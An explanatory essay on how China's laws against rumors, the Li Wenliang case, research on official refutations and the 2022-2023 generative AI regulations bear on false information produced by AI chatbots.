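# How China's rules against rumors govern generative AI

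## How Chinese law defines and punishes rumors

Police in China can detain someone for up to ten days without a trial for spreading rumors, and courts can send people to prison for up to seven years over false reports of disasters. Most of this law is older than generative AI. China's legislature passed the police offense in 2005, the country's top court and top prosecutors extended several crimes to online speech in 2013, and the legislature added a crime of false disaster news in 2015. Since 2022, regulators have also required AI companies to keep false information out of what their systems produce. This duty relies on an older concept of forbidden falsehood that is less clear than it seems.

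### What counts as a rumor

Chinese statutes use the word for rumor, *yaoyan* (谣言), without defining it. Global Voices' *What's a Rumor?* (2013) collected some of the complaints Chinese critics made about this during a national campaign against online rumors that year. Wang Zhangyang, a professor at the Central Institute of Socialism, told the party newspaper Global Times that the campaign had grown into a national movement before the authorities had settled what a rumor was. Wang also said that local police forces were each taking their own approach and that some might have quotas to meet.

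In practice, officials use the word "rumor" for claims that are false, unverified, or denied by officials. One post is often all three. After a magnitude 4.4 earthquake in Ludian county, Yunnan, on October 10, 2025, a resident surnamed Pan posted on the video app Douyin that it had killed four people and injured 24. Pan admitted inventing the casualties to attract traffic, according to Huanqiu's *男子编造地震伤亡虚假信息博流量,被警方依法处罚* (2025), a police report on the Global Times's Chinese site. The falsehood can be minor. China Digital Times, which tracks Chinese censorship, noted the arrest of a woman in Xi'an who had posted a video falsely claiming that it was snowing there.

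Some unverified claims turn out to be right. Kecheng Fang, in a chapter of Wasserman and Madrid-Morales's *Disinformation in the Global South* (2022), starts from the everyday sense of a rumor as a claim that circulates without solid evidence. Fang then turns to the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, who called rumors "improvised news" that people piece together from whatever data and guesses they have when they need information in an uncertain situation and cannot get it. The best-known Chinese example is the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang, whom police reprimanded in January 2020 over a warning about a new illness. The law goes further on earthquakes by reserving predictions to the state, so a private forecast is unlawful even if it proves correct.

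The hardest cases are those where the main evidence against a claim is an official denial. Fang quotes the French scholar Jean-Noël Kapferer, who considers the notion of an "official" source political because it depends on who has the authority to speak. In one such case, from Chongqing in 2026, police took action against a user surnamed Li, who had posted that the Jiefangbei shopping district had banned commercial photography and that special police were arresting people on the spot. The notice in Huanqiu's *编造“解放碑禁止商拍 特警现场抓人”谣言,网民李某被警方依法查处* (2026) calls this a rumor. It also explains that in 2025 five district agencies had announced a ban on photographers who pester tourists or occupy public space for long periods, and that police deal with those who break the law. There was therefore a restriction, but it was narrower than Li's post claimed. The only check the notice mentions is a query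 to the departments concerned.

### Four offenses

Chinese authorities can choose among several charges when they decide that someone has spread a falsehood. The four below matter most, and only the last has a numerical threshold.

| Offense | Conduct | State of mind | Test of harm | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police offense (Article 29 of the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, formerly Article 25) | Spreading rumors; falsely reporting dangers, epidemics, disasters or police emergencies | Deliberate | Disturbance of public order | 10 days' detention and a 1,000-yuan fine |
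| False disaster news (Criminal Law, Article 291-1, paragraph 2) | Inventing or passing on false information about the same four subjects | Invention, or deliberate spreading by someone who knows it is false | Serious disturbance of social order | 7 years in prison |
| Picking quarrels (Criminal Law, Article 293) | Inventing or passing on false information online to stir up trouble | Invention, or knowledge that someone invented it | Serious public disorder | 5 years in prison |
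| Defamation (Criminal Law, Article 246) | Inventing facts that damage a person's reputation, or passing them on | Invention, or knowledge that someone invented them | 5,000 views, 500 reposts or other "serious circumstances" | 3 years in prison |

### The police offense

The Public Security Administration Punishments Law covers conduct that is too minor for a criminal court. According to NPC Observer's *NPC Calendar* (2025), it works like a criminal code and a code of criminal procedure in one, except that the police investigate, decide and punish without a judge. A person can contest the penalty afterwards through an administrative review or a lawsuit, as the Library of Congress' *FALQs* (2020) explains.

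The legislature overhauled this law in June 2025, and the new text took effect on January 1, 2026. The rumor clause moved from Article 25 to Article 29. Detention is still five to ten days in ordinary cases, and up to five days, or a fine alone, in milder ones. The Pingdingshan Public Security Bureau's side-by-side comparison, *《中华人民共和国治安管理处罚法》（2012版 VS 2025版）新旧对照表*, shows that the top fine doubled from 500 to 1,000 yuan. The revision also added disasters to the dangers, epidemics and police emergencies that nobody may falsely report, and inserted "deliberately" (故意) before "spreading rumors".

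That last change matters most. The old clause mentioned intent only at the end, in the phrase about otherwise intentionally disturbing public order, so it was unclear whether a person who spread a rumor had to intend anything. Under the English text in the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Penalties for Violations* (2025), the spreading itself must now be deliberate. But neither version explicitly requires the person to know the claim is false. Someone can deliberately post a false claim they believe, and whether that counts as "deliberately spreading rumors" depends on what the police consider a rumor, which the law leaves open.

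Police notices give some idea of how officers fill the gap. In April 2025 Zhejiang Legal Daily (2025) printed a list of cases from several provinces, most of them about earthquakes, fires and floods. A 48-year-old in Xinjiang, for example, had posted that an earthquake in Baicheng county had killed three people and damaged 65 homes. The police use a formula in these notices, stating that the post drew wide attention and discussion online, caused panic among local residents, and disturbed public order. In a Shanxi case about a supposed trafficking gang, they mention no panic and go directly from attention to disorder. The motive they give is a wish to gain followers or attract attention, and none of the complete entries claims that the person wanted to disturb anyone.

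Punishments at this level can be light. Pan, who invented the four earthquake deaths, confessed, cooperated and paid a fine of 300 yuan. Under the revised law, police must reduce or waive a penalty if the person has undone the harm, and they cannot punish an offense they failed to discover within six months.

### The crime of false disaster news

On November 1, 2015, an amendment to the Criminal Law added a second paragraph to Article 291-1. According to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2015), a statement issued that week, the paragraph covers anyone who "fabricates or deliberately spreads" false information about dangerous situations, disease, disasters or police matters and so seriously disturbs social order. Cases with "serious consequences" carry a maximum sentence of seven years.

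This is narrower than the police offense. It does not cover a false story about a film star's divorce, and its text refers to false information, where the police law has only "rumors". Human Rights Watch still objected that the law leaves "rumor" unclear, and warned that people could be prosecuted for merely asking questions about a local disaster or reposting news of one. Read literally, the wording gives both groups some protection, because a question is not false information and an innocent reposter does not know that the news is false. The organization's stronger point is that authorities had already detained people for questioning official casualty figures or publishing other versions of events, from the SARS epidemic in 2003 to the chemical explosion in Tianjin in 2015. Officials also hold most of the information on the article's four subjects, so a court deciding whether a death toll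 was false will usually have little besides the government's figure to compare it with.

Chinese criminal lawyers disagree about how broad the crime should be. The law-journal article *网络谣言刑事治理的理念、路径与方案*, on how criminal law should treat online rumors, argues for a narrow definition. Under that definition, a rumor is punishable only if it is false, asserts a fact rather than an opinion, and bears closely on real life. Anyone who passes it on must also have actually known it was false. The article would exclude posts that cause a stir online but no disorder offline, so a court that followed it would have to dismiss any case based only on the "attention and discussion" in the police formula.

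### The 2013 interpretation

*Judicial move aims at online rumors* (An and Cao, 2013), in the state-run China Daily, reported that police in the summer of 2013 were detaining people over online rumors with little guidance, and that the results differed from province to province. On September 9, the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the top prosecution office, responded with a judicial interpretation, a document in which they instruct lower courts how to apply a statute. It took effect the next day. China Justice Observer's *Interpretation on Several Issues concerning the Application of Laws* lists it as valid. In 2023, officials cited it as a legal basis for *关于依法惩治网络暴力违法犯罪的指导意见*, joint opinions on online abuse from the court, the procuratorate and the Ministry of Public Security.

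The interpretation's well-known numerical thresholds apply only to defamation. Defamation is a crime in China only when the circumstances are "serious". Zhengzhou Evening News' *有了标准，才好治谣言* (2013) lists the interpretation's criteria for online cases: the same defamatory post reaches 5,000 views or 500 reposts; the victim or a close relative suffers a mental breakdown, self-harms or commits suicide; or the author has already had an administrative penalty for defamation within two years. The list ends with a catch-all clause. The victim normally has to bring the case. Prosecutors may step in only if the defamation gravely harms social order or national interests. The interpretation gives seven grounds for this, including mass protests, ethnic conflict and damage to the national image. People who repost a defamatory claim without knowing that someone made it up are not guilty, even if the victim's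 reputation suffers.

Article 293 of the Criminal Law punishes "picking quarrels and provoking trouble," a crime that grew out of the older crime of hooliganism. One provision covers creating a disturbance in a public place, which the court and the procuratorate decided includes the internet. A user who invents false information, or spreads it knowing that it was invented, can therefore commit the crime by stirring up trouble and causing serious public disorder. The crime doesn't require a minimum number of views or reposts, or a victim.

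A Beijing court convicted Qin Zhihui, an employee of an online marketing company, of both crimes. *Blurring Social Order With Public Sentiment* (Li and Hallin, 2024) recounts that the court relied on the 500 reposts to convict him of defaming a television host, a general and a political adviser. The court also convicted him of picking quarrels over false stories about a train crash, where the harm was that readers had come to question the government's credibility. It sentenced Qin to three years in prison.

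Foreign coverage often mixed the two up. WAMC's *New Chinese Law Cracks Down on Rumor Mongers* (2013) applied the numbers to anyone who intentionally posts a rumor. It covered Yang Hui, 16, reportedly the first person to face arrest under the new rule. The case collapsed and police released him.

The court's spokesman, Sun Jungong, defended the thresholds as a limit on prosecutors. Sun argued that a concrete list would make the law easier to apply and would protect the public's right to speak, since a defamatory post below the thresholds is not a crime. Economic Observer's *China's Top Court Outlines Legal Limits to Online Speech* (2013) reported that Sun also promised that people who exposed official corruption would not be held liable for factual errors unless they had made things up to hurt someone. The other official reason was public demand. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Beijing To Crack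 Down On Social Media 'Slanderous Rumors'* (2013) quoted the argument that rumors had hurt people and that society wanted punishment "with one voice".

Human Rights Watch, in a 2013 statement also titled *China*, called 500 reposts a low bar on a network where popular topics get several times as many, and predicted that the real targets would be whistleblowers and critics. Many Chinese objections were more practical. Liu Deliang, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, told China Daily that the number of clicks does not necessarily reflect the harm to a victim. A commentator translated by Global Voices joked that anyone who wanted an enemy jailed could hire 500 people to repost the enemy's message. Chinese lawyers are still working on how to handle reposts that the author does not control. Wang and Wu (2025), in *On the Judicial Judgment of Dissemination Situation of Online Defamatory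 Information*, treat other people's reposts as an intervening cause that a court must weigh before it blames the author for the spread.

A 2013 analysis on the media-law blog Inforrm raised the question of how a court would establish whether a factual claim is true. Li and Hallin's study of 554 final judgments in defamation and picking-quarrels cases, from September 2013 to the end of 2021, gives a partial answer. Courts convicted in 30 percent of the cases brought by private citizens, and usually acquitted because the statement was true or had not been proved false. They convicted in 85 percent of the defamation cases brought by prosecutors and 99 percent of the picking-quarrels cases. In the picking-quarrels judgments, courts mainly cited damage to social order and gave little weight to whether the content was true.

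The conviction rates alone are weak evidence, because Chinese courts seldom acquit anyone whom prosecutors charge. The difference in reasoning is more informative. Li and Hallin write that truth is not a required element of the picking-quarrels charge, yet the 2013 interpretation explicitly refers to "false information". Some judgments may not address whether the story was false because the defendant had already confessed to making it up. If confessions do not explain all of these judgments, courts have been convicting people of spreading falsehoods without first deciding that the statements were false.

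### Regulators, platforms and official refutations

The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) runs the police, publishes most rumor cases, and drafted the revised punishments law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content. In 2016, according to China Daily, it forbade media outlets to quote unconfirmed social media posts "blindly". This rule requires verification, so it applies even when a post is accurate. A year later, the CAC announced a database of people who work in online news and a blacklist of "fake news" platforms, according to Caixin Global's *Quick Take* (2017).

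Platforms do much of the daily policing of rumors. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, prohibits users from making or spreading false news that disturbs the economic or social order. It also requires companies to stop transmitting banned content, delete it, keep records and report it to the authorities. To make companies comply, officials summoned 2,003 website operators for talks and suspended 1,370 sites in 2017, according to China Daily. That June, the messaging app WeChat introduced a tool that tells users whether an article they have read contains a rumor.

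The government also publishes refutations (*piyao*), notices declaring that a circulating claim is false. The main national outlet for them is the Joint Rumor-Debunking Platform, which the CAC hosts and the website of the state news agency Xinhua manages. Fang's chapter in Wasserman and Madrid-Morales compares the platform with American fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact. Their pages look alike, including the colored ratings beside each claim, but Fang concludes that the platform adopted the form of fact-checking without the independence. American fact-checkers mostly examine what politicians say and keep their distance from the state, while the state uses the Chinese platform to examine what the public says.

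A refutation can still be correct and useful. In June 2025, after floods washed mining waste into a river in Guangxi, people downstream in Guangdong read online that the water in Zhaoqing and Yunfu was no longer safe to drink. Huanqiu's *今日辟谣(2025年6月27日)* (2025), a daily list of refutations, labeled this a rumor. It confirmed the abnormal antimony levels upstream and noted that both cities had begun an emergency response. Its evidence that the tap water was safe was the two city governments' own announcements. Residents could learn from it what the authorities had found, but had no independent measurement to check it against.

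All of these offenses depend on what a person knew or intended, which makes them awkward to apply when a program wrote the sentence. A language model is software that takes in text and calculates which words are likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions improve. They then fine-tune it with sample answers and ratings so that it gives useful replies and declines certain requests, with replies called refusals. Developers can also filter, by removing unwanted text before training, blocking certain questions, or checking answers before users see them. Training rewards likely wording, which is often but not always true, so a model can produce fluent falsehoods that nobody asked for, which engineers call hallucinations.

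## Li Wenliang's warning, a rumor that was true

On December 30, 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, warned his medical school classmates in a group chat that seven people had SARS, which had killed nearly 800 people in 2003. Four days later, police had Li sign a reprimand. The patients actually had a disease caused by a new coronavirus closely related to the SARS virus. Li caught it too and died on February 7, 2020. Public anger led the central government to investigate, which produced an unusually detailed record of how police came to treat a largely accurate warning as a rumor.

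### The message and the reprimand

Most of the timeline comes from investigators at the National Supervisory Commission, the state's anti-corruption agency, whose findings Xinhua (2020) published in full. On December 27, a respiratory specialist at another Wuhan hospital reported three cases of unexplained pneumonia. Two days later, the hospital reported four more, all linked to the Huanan seafood market. The city health commission sent two urgent internal notices on December 30, and someone posted the first one online within 12 minutes.

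Li heard about the cases from a colleague at about 5:30 that afternoon and told his classmates in a group chat at 5:43. He wrote that doctors had confirmed seven SARS cases from the market and that the patients were in isolation in his hospital's emergency department. He attached an 11-second video of a lung scan and a laboratory result positive for SARS coronavirus with "high confidence". An hour later he added that it was definitely a coronavirus, but the laboratory was still working out which type. He asked his classmates to warn their families and not to spread the news further, but screenshots of the chat soon circulated widely.

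The next day, the health commission confirmed 27 cases of viral pneumonia in a public bulletin and said investigators had found no clear transmission between people and no infected medical staff. On January 1, Wuhan police announced that they had "taken legal measures" against eight people for spreading rumors about the illness. The South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus ‘rumour’ crackdown by Wuhan police slammed by China’s top court* reports that the police did not name the eight or explain what they had posted. Human Rights in China's *Wuhan Police's Reprimand Coronavirus Whistleblower Dr. Li Wenliang* translates the accusation as sharing "false information online without verification", which treats a false claim and an unchecked one as the same offense. Most accounts count Li among the eight, although the police station visit that the investigators describe took place two days after the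 announcement.

That visit, on January 3, lasted about an hour. The officer who questioned Li normally did desk work, and signed the reprimand with both their own name and that of a colleague who was not in the room. Under the reprimand, Li had to accept that his comments "were not factual and broke the law", according to Big Think's *Study*, an article about later research on false denials. The document also threatened him with arrest. The police relied on the health commission's bulletin as evidence that Li was wrong.

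Li went back to work and on January 6 treated an 82-year-old eye patient who developed a fever the next day. Li had a fever by January 10. His hospital could not test for the virus until January 27, and he received a positive result on January 31, a week before he died.

### The court commentary

By then the Supreme People's Court, which had helped write the 2013 interpretation on online rumors, had already criticized the police. On January 28, the court's social media account published an article by a judge, whom AFP's *China's top court rebukes police for virus 'rumour' crackdown* (2020) named as Tang Xinghua. Tang agreed that the messages were inaccurate, since the disease was not SARS, but did not consider them fabricated. Tang wrote that if the public had believed the "rumor", people might have started wearing masks, disinfecting and avoiding the market, and the country might have controlled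 the new disease better.

Tang derived a test from this, which Quartz translated at length. Authorities should tolerate "false information" if it is basically true, those who publish and spread it have no malicious intent, and it has not caused serious harm. Tang added that punishing everything "not totally accurate" was neither legally necessary nor technically possible, and that it damaged the government's credibility. Tang argued that timely disclosure would address the cause of rumors, while police action only treated the symptoms.

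The Wuhan police replied the next day that they had called the group in because its members had falsely described the illness as SARS. They said they had only talked to the members and had not warned, detained or fined them. If Li was one of the eight, his signed reprimand contradicts this. The police judged the message by whether it named the disease correctly, while Tang considered what a reader who believed it would have done.

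Tang's approach is more sensible, but it would have been hard to apply on January 3. Scientists did not identify the new virus until January 7, so an officer who wanted to know whether Li's message was "basically true" would have had to ask the same health officials who had just reported no clear spread between people. Tang's article also still called for criminal punishment of anyone who deliberately inflated death tolls to cause panic, or who "recklessly" attacked the national government's handling of epidemics, which a person could do with accurate facts.

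The commentary did not change the law. It was not a ruling or a judicial interpretation, and it acknowledged that courts have no say over punishments that local police impose. An example of formal guidance is the set of opinions on epidemic-related offenses that the Supreme People's Court (2020) issued on February 6 with the top procuratorate and two ministries. The commentary also left the police to define what a rumor is. In Penn Today's *How the coronavirus has tested China’s system of information control*, Guobin Yang of the University of Pennsylvania says it is "still up to the public-security people to decide."

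Police also kept using that power. On February 21 the MPS announced that police had handled 5,511 cases of making up or deliberately spreading false and harmful information about the epidemic. Fang's chapter in Wasserman and Madrid-Morales draws on a list of such cases compiled by Chinese Human Rights Defenders, and most of the cases on it date from late January and early February. So the commentary did not immediately restrain the police, if it restrained them at all.

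### The inquiry

On the day Li died, the National Supervisory Commission decided to send a team to Wuhan. On March 19, the team reported that the reprimand was "improper" and that the police had not followed proper procedure. It advised the local authorities to have the reprimand revoked. The Wuhan police revoked it, apologized to Li's family and disciplined two officers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China offers apology as Wuhan sees second day with no new cases*.

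The investigators found that Li had not meant to disturb public order and that his messages had helped draw attention to the outbreak, but they never declared that he had been right. They noted that he had forwarded the information without checking it, before experts had made a diagnosis, and that part of it did "not entirely" match the facts. They also pointed out that the law on infectious diseases sets strict approval procedures for releasing information about an epidemic. They did not criticize those procedures or suggest that police should stop using a health bulletin to decide which warnings are false.

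Critics thought the report protected powerful officials. The China Project's *CCP report on death of Dr. Li Wenliang scapegoats Wuhan police* makes that complaint in its title. China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) argues that the leadership wanted to claim Li for the Communist Party and keep him from becoming an opposition hero. The report supports this reading, since it stresses that Li was a party member and accuses "hostile forces" of presenting him as an opponent of the system.

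### Early warnings and false alarms

The case supports a broader argument against letting officials decide what is false. A warning about a disaster is most useful before the authorities have confirmed it. Until then, neither a correct warning nor a false alarm matches an official statement, and both may contradict one, so an officer who compares posts with the latest bulletin will stop both. Most alarming posts during an epidemic may well be false, so the officer will usually be right, but the people wrongly stopped will be the few who noticed something early. Others who see what happened to them may keep quiet the next time.

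This can happen without officials lying, because they may not know yet or may not be allowed to speak. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, told state television that the city had been slow to disclose information partly because he needed permission from higher authorities. So official silence in early January was poor evidence that nothing was wrong.

China Media Project's *The Vicious Cycle of Rumor in China* (2023) goes further and argues that a substantially true claim can still be "politically false" if it threatens the party's control of public opinion. It cites an article by a Chinese professor who worried about internet users, rather than the party, guiding public opinion. That article is thin evidence of what police officers think when they open a case, but Fang's study of official refutations during the pandemic points the same way. Fang and an assistant coded 751 articles from the government's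 Joint Rumor-Debunking Platform and from Jiao Zhen, a fact-checking site run by the technology company Tencent. Both sites rated every claim that questioned the government's response to the pandemic as false. About nine in ten articles cited only one source, and when that source was a government body, the article never cited another, so these checks were unlikely to find the government wrong. Some of the claims were surely false, and Fang did not check them independently.

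The same sites could also be too lenient. Jiao Zhen checked at least eight claims that traditional Chinese medicine worked against COVID-19 and rated most of them "no conclusion". It gave that rating to the claim that an antibacterial genital lotion could prevent diseases like SARS, even though the pharmacist who wrote the article had found no solid study to support it. Fang suspects the site was afraid of angering the authorities, who were promoting traditional medicine.

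### The case for punishing disaster rumors

Some false claims during the epidemic were dangerous. KrASIA's *How WeChat and Weibo fight coronavirus fake news* describes posts recommending strong alcohol and smoking as protection against the virus, and reports that people threw cats and dogs from tower blocks after reading that pets could spread it. Cao (2020), in *Action taken to curb false rumors*, cites a false story that supplies for medical workers from a Shanghai hospital had been stolen after reaching Wuhan. A government that waited for certainty before responding to such claims would act too late.

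Defenders can also say that the law already protects people like Li, because spreading false disaster news is a crime only if the person made it up or knew it was false. Li believed his message and had a laboratory report supporting it, so a court applying the statute properly should acquit someone in his position.

But Li never reached a court. A desk officer reprimanded him within an hour, and no one with authority formally found that he had meant no disorder until 11 weeks later, after his death and a national investigation. In the cases that Fang examined, too, only a few people faced criminal charges, and the most common penalties were administrative detention and reprimands. Police impose these lighter penalties themselves, so the requirement of knowledge or intent protects a person only if the police apply it or someone later reviews their decision.

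The harm from rumors gives officials a good reason to answer them quickly, but a weaker reason to punish people who pass on what they sincerely believe. In Li's case, punishment probably made the danger worse. Officials could have publicly corrected the name of the disease and kept the warning.

### What official refutations do

The political scientist Haifeng Huang has tested whether such replies work. *A War of (Mis)Information* (Huang, 2017) reports two experiments from 2012 with Chinese internet users, 631 in the first and 799 in the second. In each experiment, a control group read no rumors, a second group read two rumors about the government, and three other groups read the same rumors along with a refutation of one, the other, or both. Participants then rated their trust in the government on seven-point scales, and those who had read the rumors also rated how much they believed them.

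One rumor concerned a high-speed train crash in Wenzhou, the same accident that Qin Zhihui, the marketing employee convicted after the 2013 interpretation, had invented stories about. According to the rumor, a foreign victim's family had received 30 million euros in compensation, while each Chinese family got 915,000 yuan, or about $145,000. The government replied that it had treated all the victims alike. Huang writes in Good Authority that the rumor made participants more likely to think the government favors foreigners. The refutation made them less likely to believe the 30-million-euro figure, but it did not convince them that the government treats Chinese and foreign citizens equally.

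In both experiments, rumors generally lowered trust in the government, and refutations usually reduced belief in the rumor without restoring that trust. Refutations worked better when they offered detailed, vivid and conclusive proof, or when a public figure whom people saw as independent, such as an outspoken critic of the government, endorsed them. Huang notes that both are rare, because rumors tend to concern situations where proof is hard to find, and a critic who often defends the government soon stops looking independent.

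The participants were much younger and better educated than most Chinese internet users. Nearly four in five were in their twenties, and about 80 percent or more had been to college, so the results may not carry over to older or less educated people. Gao and Zhang's *Wedging and Chilling* is less optimistic about changing beliefs. It finds that government refutations reduce sharing by dissenting voices without changing what people think the facts are.

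In Wuhan, the denied claim turned out to be largely right, a situation Huang's first study did not cover. Wang and Huang (2020) tested it in *When “Fake News” Becomes Real*, using a rumor about car registration policy. One group saw only the rumor, another also saw the government deny it, and a third saw both and then learned that the rumor was true. At first, the denial made people believe the rumor less. But those who learned the truth trusted the denial less and were slightly less satisfied with the government. Three weeks later, when shown a new rumor and a new denial, they were much less likely to believe the denial than newcomers to the study.

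The car registration result may not apply to an epidemic, and three weeks is a short time. *Political Fact Checking and Its Effects on Public Attitudes* also offers some contrary evidence. In its experiment with 2,236 people, correcting false news that flattered the government did not reduce trust in the government. The two results are compatible if people mind a false denial more than false praise. In that case, each time officials dismiss a true warning, their later refutations become less effective, including refutations of dangerous false rumors about alcohol and pets.

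### Judging a claim before the facts are settled

A chatbot that answers questions about current events has to deal with claims like Li's before the facts are established. Suppose someone had asked one on January 2, 2020, whether there was SARS in Wuhan. An answer based only on approved content, meaning official statements and state media, would have called the story a rumor and repeated that there was no clear transmission between people. An answer based on Li's message would have named the wrong disease. A refusal would have avoided both errors but given the person no reason to wear a mask.

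The most accurate answer that day was that health officials had confirmed 27 cases of viral pneumonia, many of them linked to a market. A laboratory result circulating online pointed to a SARS coronavirus, but nobody had publicly confirmed it. The cause was still unknown, and simple precautions took little effort. This answer distinguishes unverified claims from false ones, which the police announcement of January 1 did not do. A developer can build a system to answer this way only if the rules let the system repeat an unconfirmed claim that officials have already called a rumor.

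Tang's test would not help much here. A developer cannot know in advance which early reports will prove "basically true", and malice depends on a person's intentions. The investigators excused Li because of his intentions, even though they still considered part of his message inaccurate. A program has no intentions to examine, so a regulator could judge its answer only by the text and whatever officials had confirmed by then.

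## The 2023 rules that made AI companies responsible for false output

China's older rumor offenses apply to people who spread rumors. Between November 2022 and August 2023, regulators extended the prohibition to companies whose software generates them. The Deep Synthesis Provisions of 2022 mostly treat AI as a tool that a dishonest person might misuse. The Interim Measures of 2023 make the company that offers a model responsible for the model's output, even when the user asked an honest question.

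### The Deep Synthesis Provisions

The CAC issued these provisions on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they took effect on January 10, 2023. They govern "deep synthesis", which means technology that generates or alters text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Many of the listed examples involve swapping faces or imitating voices, but the list also includes question-and-answer dialogue, so the provisions cover chatbots too.

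The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), which AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces in translation, contain three articles that deal with falsehood. Article 6 forbids providers and users from making or spreading "fake news information". Article 10 requires providers to review both what users enter and what the system produces, with software or by hand. Providers must also keep a library of features that identify illegal and "negative" content. When a provider finds such content, it must deal with it, keep a record, report it to the authorities and act against the user, for example by issuing a warning or closing the account.

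Article 11 requires each provider to set up a mechanism for refuting rumors. If a company discovers that someone has used its service to make or spread false information, it must promptly refute the rumor, keep records and tell the CAC. The article uses "rumor" and "false information" for the same thing and does not explain how a company should establish that something is false. This is fairly easy for a video of a flood that never happened, because the company's logs can show that its software made the video. The logs can't establish whether a written claim is false, because they show only who asked for the text.

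The law firm Han Kun's overview of Chinese AI rules, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), says these provisions focus on the authenticity of content. Abiri and Huang's *A Red Flag?* (2023) points out two gaps. The provisions hardly deal with training, apart from requiring companies to keep the data secure and protect personal information. They also assume that the user supplies the material and largely controls the result. That assumption suits a forged video better than a chatbot's hallucination, which may mislead the user.

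### The April 2023 draft

The CAC published draft rules for generative AI on April 11, 2023, and took comments until May 10. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. The draft was much stricter about truth. Article 4 banned "false information" from a model's output, in the same list as subversion and obscenity. A separate clause required all generated content to be "true and accurate". Article 7 also required providers to be able to ensure that their training data was true and accurate.

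Article 15 required companies to filter any output that they or their users found to break the rules. Companies also had three months to prevent the model from generating it again, through retraining or similar methods.

Taken literally, these clauses would have made every factual error a violation. Unlike the police offense, the accuracy clause did not require a disturbance of public order. If a chatbot gave the wrong year for a battle, its answer would have violated Article 4, and the company would have had three months to prevent the chatbot from repeating the error.

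Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, see the accuracy clauses as an attempt to stop hallucinations. But they think the CAC worried mainly about people using the technology to manipulate public opinion, a concern that has little to do with hallucinations such as an invented battle date.

### Why no company could guarantee the truth

A language model predicts words without checking the finished sentence against the world. Better training data reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. A model trained only on true sentences about two doctors can still attach one doctor's hospital to the other's name, because both hospitals are plausible continuations.

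Abiri and Huang summarize a seminar on the draft at which Xu Ke, a law professor at the University of International Business and Economics, argued that training data does not map directly to what a model generates, so control over the data does not give a company control over each answer. According to Sun and Zeng, industry representatives and lawyers also doubted that anyone could ensure the truth of text collected from the open internet or written by other models. Companies that build on free, publicly released models would have had an even harder time, because developers often release such models without fully disclosing the training data, and other people then modify them repeatedly.

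The three-month deadline had the same problem. A filter can block a particular sentence immediately, but retraining only makes a wrong answer less likely, and the same falsehood may come back when a user words the question differently. For some requests, such as a bedtime story, "true and accurate" does not make sense. The truth may also be unknown when the user asks, as it would have been for a question about SARS in Wuhan on January 2, 2020.

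Many of the objections came from companies. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, a later article by Sun and Zeng that compares the two versions, lists objections from Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and several other technology firms, along with research institutes connected to the industry ministry. Wang Liming, who helped draft China's civil code, argued that strict liability would hold back innovation and proposed borrowing from medical law to reduce or waive liability for flaws that are unavoidable with current technology. Su Yu, a professor at the People's Public Security University, counted six overlapping layers of security controls in the draft and considered some of them redundant.

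Abiri and Huang note that opponents of strict rules often had links to the industry, and contrast them with Liu Yanhong, an influential criminal law professor who supports preventive supervision. Liu warned that ChatGPT could produce large amounts of false information that would be difficult or expensive to verify. Her warning is a good reason to worry about the technology, but it also counts against the draft, because a company would face the same difficulty or expense if it had to verify every answer.

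### What the final text changed

The CAC and six other agencies issued the final rules in July 2023, effective August 15. The co-signers included the ministries responsible for science and industry, which have more interest in promoting AI than the CAC does. In *Comparative Analysis of China's New Generative AI Regulations* (2023), the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun attributes the softer wording on accuracy to criticism of the draft. Sun and Zeng write only that several changes appear to come from such feedback. They report that the CAC approved the new version internally on May 23, less than two weeks after the comment period ended.

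The table compares the draft with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Must be "true and accurate" | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability, depending on the type of service |
| Banned falsehoods | False information | False and harmful information |
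| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure its truth and accuracy | "Effective measures" to increase its truth and accuracy |
| After a violation | Filter the content and prevent a repeat within three months | Stop and remove the content, correct the model and report; no deadline |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people |
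| The regulation's own fine | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The narrower ban may matter as much as the softer accuracy clause. Article 4(1) now mentions false and harmful information as one example of content that other laws and regulations already prohibit. One of these, the Cybersecurity Law, bans only false information that disrupts the economic or social order. On this reading, a chatbot that gets the date of a battle wrong has not produced banned content, but one that sets off a panic by inventing a bank failure has.

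The Measures do not define "harmful", however. The Chinese phrase, 虚假有害信息, puts the adjectives for "false" and "harmful" side by side, which leaves some doubt about whether information has to be both. The CAC also kept the ban in Article 4(1) absolute, although Article 4(5) requires companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

Article 7 requires providers to train with data and underlying models from lawful sources, and to take effective measures to make the training data more true, accurate, objective and diverse. These goals can conflict. For example, a dataset diverse enough to include the group chats of Wuhan doctors in December 2019 would contain claims that the police called rumors. The Measures do not specify whether a company should judge such data by what officials said at the time or by what investigators found later.

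### Responsibility as a producer

Under Article 9, a provider is responsible as a "producer of online information content". The CAC took this term from its 2019 rules on online content, which apply to people and organizations that create, copy or publish material. According to Abiri and Huang, those rules forbid producers to fabricate fake news or spread rumors. Article 9 therefore extends the rumor ban to AI companies by putting them in the same legal category as a person who writes a post.

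The comparison is awkward because someone who writes a post chooses what to claim, whereas a chatbot's answer depends partly on the user's request, and the company's employees may never read it. Sun and Zeng think the new term is clearer than the draft's, which had no established legal meaning, but still consider the extent of the responsibility uncertain.

Article 9 also gives providers "online information security obligations", which Sun and Zeng trace to the Cybersecurity Law. These are a platform's duties, such as removing prohibited posts. An AI company therefore has a platform's duty to stop prohibited content as well as an author's responsibility for producing it.

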